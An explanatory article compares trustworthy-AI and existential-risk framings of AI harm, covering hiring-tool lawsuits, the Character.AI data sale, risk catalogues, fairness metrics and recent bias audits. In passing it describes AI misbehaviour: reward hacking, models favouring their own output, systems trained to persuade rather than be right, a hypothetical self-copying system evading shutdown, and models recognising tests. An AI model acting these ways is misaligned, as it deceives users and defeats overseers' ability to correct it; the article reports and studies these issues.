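# Trustworthy AI and existential risk: two ways of framing what can go wrong with artificial intelligence

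## The two framings and the terms they use

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe them in two main ways. Those who use the trustworthy-AI framing list the values or rights that an AI system can violate, such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and check systems against the list. Others use the existential-risk framing, which starts from the question of whether advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's power over its own future. Researchers, lawmakers and companies have built separate bodies of work around each framing, and they disagree about whether the two compete for the same money and attention or belong together.

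### A hiring tool under both framings

Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the difference between the two framings. The American company Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and a lawsuit now challenges three of its recruiting features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an account of the company's court filings, Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider.

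Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed the suit in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the tools and was rejected every time. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, so the software learns to favor similar people. Workday disputes this and says its customers control who gets rejected (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a claim of *disparate impact*, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she also allowed applicants over 40 to join together because Workday's system may "score, sort, rank, or screen" all of them in the same way (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to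 Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined, though Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. No court has decided whether the tools discriminate, and the next hearing is in March 2027.

Someone working within the trustworthy-AI framing asks whether the tool ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones, what the vendor has collected about applicants and whether they agreed to it, and whether a rejected applicant can see the score and correct a mistake. The last question is also at issue in a class action against Eightfold, a vendor that Microsoft and PayPal use. Job seekers say the company broke credit-reporting law by not letting them view and correct the information it held on them (Fortune, 2026). All of these questions concern particular people and a system already running, so in principle the right records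 would settle them, but those records can be hard to get. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert in its case did not analyse age because the data produced in discovery do not include it.

Someone working within the existential-risk framing would find the ranking tool nearly harmless in itself, because it only scores documents and the customer can switch it off. They would worry about a much more capable system that developers train in a similar way and then trust with more responsibility. They would ask whether the developers had got it to pursue what they wanted or only something that looked the same during training, and whether anyone would notice the difference. They would also ask whether people could still correct the system if it ran the whole personnel department or the electricity grid. Researchers cannot answer these questions from records of past applicants, because the system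 does not exist yet.

### Basic terms

A *harm* is damage to the life, health, rights or interests of a person or group. For example, a qualified applicant is harmed if she misses an interview because a program marked her down for her age. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 1,000 deaths and a certainty of ten deaths are very different risks, although the expected toll is ten in both cases.

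*Present harm* is harm that AI systems already in use are doing to identifiable people or groups. The harm Mobley alleges would be an example, if he proves his case. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large, sudden harm, such as mass death, whether or not humanity survives it. An example is the risk that a terrorist group uses an AI model to make a pathogen that kills ten million people. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

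*Existential risk* is narrower. It is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity would recover. The permanent loss of power could happen without anyone dying. For example, people might live in comfort while AI systems made every important decision and humans could never regain control of those decisions.

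*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. A system that copied itself onto servers its developer could not find, and kept running there, would be a case even if it did little damage. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so a misbehaving program that engineers shut down the same afternoon does not qualify. The worst scenario that experts discuss is extinction, which some find plausible and others do not. Bengio and colleagues also describe a *passive* form, in which people lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions, even though no system resists them. Even the hiring tool could play a small part in that, if almost every employer left its choices to similar software.

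*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A ranking tool is aligned with an employer if it puts forward the people the employer would have picked after reading every application carefully. Even a perfectly aligned tool can still be unfair, because it will favour young applicants if the employer does. It therefore matters whose intentions the term refers to. Bengio and colleagues allow that they could be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole.

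A *proxy objective* is a measurable target that stands in for what people actually want and can differ from it. An employer wants the person who will do the job best, but screening software can score only what is in the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when AI also writes the application. They had eleven language models each write a cover letter for 500 candidates, fifty for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. A candidate's score depended on which model had written the letter, even though all eleven letters described the same person. The researchers traced most of the effect to stylistic features such as how readable a letter was and how closely it matched the advertisement. In the worst pairing of letter-writing models, about two in twenty-five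 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones for this reason alone.

That is a worst case in a simulation, and the screeners' preferences were much weaker when they were given the CV as well as the letter. The most favoured writer's advantage fell from 0.45 of a point to 0.12. The figure of two lost candidates comes from the version with the CV. The researchers had no record of who would have done the job well, so they also had to use a proxy, counting a candidate as strong when the text of the CV was close to that of the job description.

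Their result matters under either framing. The two small models that an applicant can run on a laptop for free ranked lowest, which raises a question of fairness to people who cannot pay for a better one. Some screeners also gave letters they had written higher marks than other screeners gave those letters. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) similarly reports that most of the models tested rated résumés they had written above human-written equivalents. No employer asked for this preference, and a researcher who worries about much stronger systems would see it as a mild case of a general problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a more troubling case, an experiment in which feedback on AI systems' answers made the systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

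An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending email, over many steps. An agent told to fill a vacancy could write and post the advertisement, read the applications, email the best candidates and book the interviews, without anyone approving each step. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026.

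Both framings are now largely about agents, because agents have improved so fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the *50% time horizon*, the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).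 METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that progress is also becoming harder to measure.

### Two research communities

"AI ethics" and "AI safety" name research communities, and neither matches one of the two framings exactly. AI ethics works mostly within the trustworthy-AI framing. AI safety studies misaligned, misused or uncontrollable AI, and much of its research does not concern extinction. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, Häggström (2026) calls both terms "fuzzy around the edges". He writes that, roughly, AI ethics covers the more incremental effects of present-day AI, while AI safety puts more weight on the transformative consequences of future AI.

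AI ethics grew out of older concerns about discrimination and about institutions making decisions by formula. Some of its tools are old too. In the two hiring lawsuits, Mobley's lawyers rely on anti-discrimination law that goes back to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the job seekers suing Eightfold rely on a statute meant for credit bureaus. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the community's academic roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its members tend to take a *sociotechnical* approach, studying a system together with the people and institutions that use it. When a hiring tool disadvantages Black applicants, they look for the cause in the code, in the decades of hiring decisions recorded in the data, and in the employer's reasons for buying the tool. Their remedies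 therefore include regulation and giving the people affected a say in the design.

Two regular conferences on this work began in 2018: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) counted 942 FAccT papers and 833 AIES papers up to July 2025.

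The other lineage begins with Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, founding figures of computing who worried that people might fail to control machines. Roytburg and Miller start its modern history with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both wrote about *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Bostrom argued that its arrival could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so alignment research has to come first. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and believes that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and wipe out humanity.

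The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this philosophy into an engineering agenda with five problems. A system may cause damage that its objective does not account for (negative side effects). It may find a way to score well without doing the task (reward hacking). Its work may be too extensive or difficult for people to check (scalable oversight). It may try something dangerous while it is learning (safe exploration), or fail when conditions differ from those in training (distributional shift). None of the five requires superintelligence, and a résumé screener could have most of them. Technical research on alignment grew from this agenda, along with work on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, and on *control*, which aims to contain a system whose alignment nobody can confirm. Roytburg and Miller also see a strong influence from effective altruism,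 a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good and treats preventing extinction as a moral priority.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and many of its results first appear as preprints or blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection to get a body of papers comparable with the other framing's.

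Many people belong to both communities. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by whether they used the vocabulary of safety, of ethics or of both. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both vocabularies. Sharing keywords is a weaker connection than sharing aims, however, and only 9.5% of individual papers mixed the two vocabularies. Authors also mostly collaborated within their own community. Official documents combine the two framings as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has "trustworthy" in its subtitle and a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy in 2025 and dropped them in 2026 to focus on frontier risks, but the 2026 edition still has chapters on manipulation, jobs and human autonomy.

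## How the concerns are listed and sorted

Governments, companies and researchers have written hundreds of *catalogues*, or published lists of AI principles, requirements or risks. These are hard to compare because they contain different kinds of things.

### What the main catalogues contain

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, lists values. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves. It has five principles, which read as follows since a revision in 2024:

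- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The OECD's second principle used to be titled "Human centered values and fairness", with no mention of privacy (*OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*). According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now endorse the list. A government can use it to explain what its AI policy is for, but nobody could measure inclusive growth by inspecting a program.

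UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also starts from values. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists four: human rights and dignity, peaceful and just societies, diversity, and a flourishing environment. It then sets out ten principles, including human oversight and the right to privacy, and eleven areas of policy. According to the *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), forty-eight member states sent comments on the first draft, so the Recommendation is a diplomatic compromise as well as a statement of ethics.

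*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, lists seven requirements that a particular system should meet: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The group added a list of questions for developers to ask about their own product.

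The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes mainly for engineers and risk managers. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including "valid and reliable", "secure and resilient" and "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST assumes that some bias will remain and wants organisations to measure and control it.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, list what could go wrong. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), extracts risks from other people's catalogues and puts them in a database. The first version had about 770 entries from 43 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), and the March 2026 edition of the paper counts 1,725 entries from 74. The researchers sort these entries in two ways. One is by cause: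 whether a human or an AI brings the harm about, whether on purpose or by accident, and whether before or after the system's release. The other is by type of harm. It has seven domains, which divide into 24 kinds of risk:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

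Vincent Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2020), an article in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, is closer to a catalogue of arguments. Its ten main headings are topics that philosophers debate, such as privacy, opacity, bias and employment. One of them is whether a machine could be a moral agent, which would not fit on NIST's list because it is not a harm.

If Workday's hiring software does mark down older applicants, each of these catalogues could include the problem under a different description. The OECD would treat it as a violation of a value, the European group as a failure to meet a requirement, and NIST as badly managed bias. Slattery and colleagues would classify it as a risk of unfair discrimination, and Müller would treat it as an example in the debate about biased decisions.

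### What the comparisons found

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena made the best-known comparison of principles, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). They searched the web for guidelines, followed links between them and coded the text of 84 documents. They found eleven principles, none of which appeared in all 84. Transparency was in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, privacy in 47, and sustainability in only 14.

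A year later, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and sorted their contents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, and privacy in 97% of them, compared with 56% in the earlier study. Most of that gap is probably due to method, because Fjeld's team chose well-known documents and counted a theme as present if a document included any one of its several principles. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues later reviewed 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023) and found at least 17 principles, with transparency again the most common.

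Transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy keep coming up, but Jobin and her co-authors reported that documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it bound and how to put it into practice. For some writers, transparency means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. For others, it means explaining how a model reached a particular decision, which a company that easily meets the first definition may be unable to do.

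Slattery and colleagues give "privacy" as their example of one name used for different risks. In one document, it refers to a model leaking personal information from its training data. In another, it means freedom from government surveillance, which fixing the leak would not protect.

They also counted how often each of their 24 kinds of risk appeared in the 74 documents. The average document covered eight, and the range was one to twenty. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of documents, weapons and other mass harm in 60%, and loss of privacy in 56%. AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes appeared in 49%, much closer to the figure for privacy than one would expect given how separate the two research communities are. The welfare of AI systems appeared in 3%.

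The 49% may be somewhat high. The researchers excluded papers about a single category of risk, such as unfair decisions, yet their collection includes *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* and *AGI Safety Literature Review*, which both deal mainly with alignment. The counts also measure how often people write about a risk, not how likely it is. The same caution applies to the sorting by cause, where the harm comes after release in 62% of the entries and before it in only 13%, with the rest spanning both or unclear. Slattery and colleagues worry that this could lead people to overlook threats from the development process itself.

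### Where catastrophic risk sits

Lists of principles rarely have a heading for extinction or loss of control. The closest heading is usually "safety" or "human oversight", which can cover anything from a faulty braking system to a machine that nobody can switch off. Lists of risks usually do have an entry for extinction or loss of control, sometimes as a main heading. For example, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, lists four major types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

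*International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups. The definitions below come from Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an article on a legal blog, and the contents of each group from IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from a sustainable-development institute. *Malicious use* means that someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm, and it covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. *Malfunctions*, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits, are unreliability and loss of control. *Systemic risks*, the broader harms to society from widespread use, are effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

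This arrangement groups harms by cause, not by severity. Fraud with a cloned voice is therefore listed under the same heading as a biological attack, and a chatbot that invents a legal citation is listed with the possible loss of human control over the world. Grouping by cause helps anyone looking for remedies, because safeguards against criminals differ from fixes for systems that misbehave by themselves. But the headings alone don't show that one entry might be millions of times worse than another under the same heading.

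| Catalogue | What its authors list | Place of loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Five values | No heading; the nearest text, added in 2024, is about overriding or decommissioning systems that misbehave |
| UNESCO | Four values, ten principles | No heading; the nearest principle is human oversight |
| EU expert group | Seven requirements | No heading; the nearest requirement is human agency and oversight |
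| NIST | Seven characteristics | No heading; the text advises halting development where "catastrophic risks are present" |
| Müller | Ten debates | Part of the last debate, on the "singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence) |
| Slattery and colleagues | 24 kinds of risk | One entry, AI pursuing its own goals, with related entries on dangerous capabilities and human agency |
| Bengio and colleagues | Three groups of risks | One of two topics under malfunctions |
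| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Four types of risk | A main heading |

### Character.AI in three catalogues

Character.AI lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. Several families have sued the company, alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Megan Garcia brought the best-known case in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. By then the company had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters (Giella (2026), in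 *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The assets for sale included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Of those accounts, 2.1 million belonged to registered minors, some of whom had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the first bidder was a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it, and that the proposed contract put no limits on what it could do with the data. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale and that the company had promised users not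 to sell their information.

The same bidder won the auction with an offer of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling to a data buyer. It said the chats were moving with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that the buyer would get no accounts or data from users under 18. The states' objection went further and also covered chats that adult users had written as minors. The bankruptcy court will hold a hearing on the sale on 7 and 8 December.

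The OECD's five values cover the whole case only because they are so broad. The deaths come under well-being and safety, and the sale comes under privacy. None of the headings is about children or emotional dependence, and a company that sells chat histories can profess the same values as an attorney general who tries to stop the sale. In its announcement, Character.AI commits the buyer to "high safety and privacy standards".

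Slattery and colleagues are much more specific. One of their 24 risks is "overreliance and unsafe use", and their description includes a user who forms a connection with an AI, asks it for therapy during a mental-health crisis, and gets destructive advice. Only a third of the 74 documents included this kind of risk, so in most earlier catalogues the deaths would have had to go under another heading, perhaps toxic content, or be left out.

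The sale fits their scheme less well. Their privacy entry is mainly about AI systems that memorise and leak personal data, or infer it from other information, but here a bankrupt company auctioned its records and no AI leaked them. The sale probably belongs under the entry's line about unexpected or unauthorised sharing. The deaths are also hard to sort by cause. A coder must choose between the AI, the humans who offered it to teenagers, and an "other" category for harm that arises between the two, which is much like the choice a jury might have had to make.

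The deaths fit under the chapter on human autonomy in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which deals with companion apps. The sale does not fit under any of the report's topics, which no longer include privacy. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* explains that the report covers "emerging risks" linked to the most capable systems. Less capable chatbots can also harm a lonely teenager.

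### The dispute over principles

Most catalogues are no help when two of their items conflict. Giella reports that Character.AI had promised in 2026 to monitor conversations more closely and to direct users who mentioned suicide towards help. This follows the safety principle. But a company that watches for signs of distress ends up with records of who is in distress, and according to the states, the sale included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to flagged users. Listing "safety" and "privacy" as separate items does not settle how much of one to give up for the other. NIST says that such trade-offs are common and leaves them to the organisation using the system.

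A related complaint is that lists don't weight the risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, so unequal performance across groups and the development of weapons each count as one entry out of 24. To try to fill this gap, some of the same researchers asked 272 experts to rate all 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

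These ratings are less useful for comparing the two framings than they look, partly because the researchers defined catastrophe broadly. More than a million deaths counted, but so did more than $100 billion in damage, which Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded, and the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. A 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about the chance of extinction. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even assuming that everyone made reasonable efforts to reduce them, which suggests that they either expect a terrible few years or find small probabilities hard to use.

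Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, made a deeper objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Many AI principles resemble the four of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that these work in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping the patient and owe the patient a formal duty. Doctors also have a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing boards can punish them. AI developers have little of this, and their duty is often to shareholders. Mittelstadt thought the apparent agreement on principles hid political disagreement, because people who want incompatible things can all sign up to "fairness".

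*Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2018), by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, gives this pessimism some experimental support. The researchers gave software-engineering students and professional developers a set of ethical dilemmas and told some of them to consider the profession's code of ethics. They found no difference between those participants' answers and everyone else's. Reading a code once is a weak test of what years of training might do, but people often give a published list no more attention than that.

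Critics also accuse companies and governments of *ethics washing*, or talking about ethics to look responsible and delay binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), just after serving on the European expert group, where his task was to help draft "red lines", things that nobody should ever do with AI. The candidates included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Metzinger wrote that members from industry resisted the phrase, and the published guidelines have only a softer section on "critical concerns". The guidelines include the list of seven requirements but not the proposal closest to the existential-risk framing. Later events only partly support his charge, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned social scoring. However, the act does not apply to military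 systems and has no general ban on AI that people cannot control.

Elizabeth Seger replied to the critics in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted much of the complaint, agreeing that nobody can derive rules for engineers from a word like "fairness". But she argued that principles are valuable mainly because they influence a professional culture. They give people a shared vocabulary and shape what they think they ought to worry about, as the principles of medical ethics have done for doctors. A nurse who objects to a treatment can say that the patient never agreed to it, and everyone on the ward understands why that matters.

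Lists have had some practical effects of this sort. The preamble to the AI Act repeats the European group's seven requirements. For CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), researchers from MIT and Georgetown University used a set of classifications, including one of AI risks, to sort more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents by what they cover. Seger's argument is weakest where a company's interests conflict with its stated principles, which is the situation Mittelstadt had in mind. In the Character.AI case, the attorneys general are relying on state privacy and consumer law. A judge can refuse the sale on those grounds, but not for breaking an OECD principle.

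## Fairness and discrimination

Fairness appears on almost every list of AI principles, but someone who calls a system "biased" may be complaining about any of four things.

*Statistical bias* is error that consistently runs in one direction, such as a kitchen scale adding 50 grams to every reading. It need not treat anyone unfairly. *Unequal allocation* means that a system gives some groups less of something valuable, such as jobs, loans or medical care. *Demeaning representation* means that a system portrays a group in an insulting or stereotyped way, even if nobody is denied a job or loan as a result. *Worse service* means that a system works less well for some groups. For example, *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study, found that face-analysis software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

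The same behaviour can cause more than one of these harms. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open models continue text in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Someone who wanted help finishing a message in their own voice would get worse service, and the change also implies that their English was wrong.

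### Three measures of fairness

Most of the mathematical work is about allocation. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out the main definitions of fairness for software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Suppose the software flags some people as high risk. In the formulas below, the vertical bar means "given", and A and B are two groups.

- *Demographic parity* requires the software to flag the same share of each group: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B).
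- *Equal error rates* require two things. Among people who will not reoffend, the software must wrongly flag the same share of each group: P(flag | no reoffence, A) = P(flag | no reoffence, B). This share is the false positive rate (FPR). Among people who will reoffend, it must miss the same share of each group: P(no flag | reoffence, A) = P(no flag | reoffence, B). This is the false negative rate (FNR).
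- *Calibration* requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone. For every score s, P(reoffence | s, A) = P(reoffence | s, B).

If the software gives only a yes or a no, calibration guarantees *predictive parity*, which means that the share of flags that are right (the positive predictive value, or PPV) is the same in both groups.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed, with a proof that only involves counting people, that software usually can't have both predictive parity and equal error rates, even though both sound like things a fair system should have.

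Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. This share is the group's *base rate*. The software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

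If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3:

| | Group A (base rate 0.5) | Group B (base rate 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
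| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

Flags are correct 70% of the time in both groups, but a harmless person is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The software also fails demographic parity, because it flags 50% of group A and 30% of group B.

The developers could equalise the error rates by flagging another 120 harmless people in group B. But then only half of the flags in group B would be right, and a judge would have to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race. More accurate software narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With a PPV of 0.9, the false positive rates fall to about 8% and 3%, still a ratio of more than two to one. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated scores around the same time.

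### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known because of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, derives the scores from 137 questions and does not disclose the exact calculation. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased.

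Northpointe rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both races. Flores and colleagues defended the program in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that it was calibrated. Critics also complained that ProPublica had counted "medium" scores as high risk. ProPublica answered in its *Technical response to Northpointe* that counting only "high" scores made the disparity worse. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk.

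Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct. The criterion of equal error rates supports ProPublica's case, while calibration and predictive parity support Northpointe's. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a program with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Demographic parity would also count against COMPAS, but Chouldechova sees little reason to require it here. She thinks it is better suited to hiring and university admissions, where an institution may want to take people from each group in equal proportion.

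The mathematics does not settle which measure should take priority. A judge who relies on the score has good reason to want calibration, and a defendant who would never reoffend has good reason to care about false positives. The choice also depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova showed that if they get longer sentences, the imbalance means that Black defendants who would not reoffend get longer sentences on average than white defendants who would not. If a high score leads to extra support instead, a false positive may even benefit the defendant. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) called the dispute "a subtle ethical question". By then Wisconsin's Supreme Court had upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

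### Recent audits of language models

People who audit language models mostly use a different test. They give a model two applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and check whether the answer changes. Economists have long tested human employers this way.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen models whether to call candidates for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, each pairing a typically Black name with a typically white one. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, picked the white names 2.12 percentage points more often, somewhat more than the 1.6-point gap economists had found at large American employers. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference.

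Salary estimates, by contrast, favoured men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave 2,484 anonymous résumés twelve identities each and showed them to five models. All five estimated a higher average salary for the men, by between 1% and 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the men's résumés had stereotypically masculine descriptions, such as "technical lead", and the women's had feminine ones, such as "people manager". When both versions had the same descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

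Newer models do better, at least with names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In 36 planned comparisons between groups, they found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. They warn against treating this as proof that the models are fair. They used only twelve basic profiles in each field, and their study could have missed small effects. The models also usually recognised the more obvious tests as tests when asked what the request was for.

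The largest gap in lending comes from much smaller models. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Each model received every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's figures and once with those of a nearby, mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income. Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest gap, denying 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but only 34.0% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white ones. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. However, the prompt stated the minority share of the neighbourhood's population, which a careful lender would leave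 out.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave nine AI models 1,000 emergency medical cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

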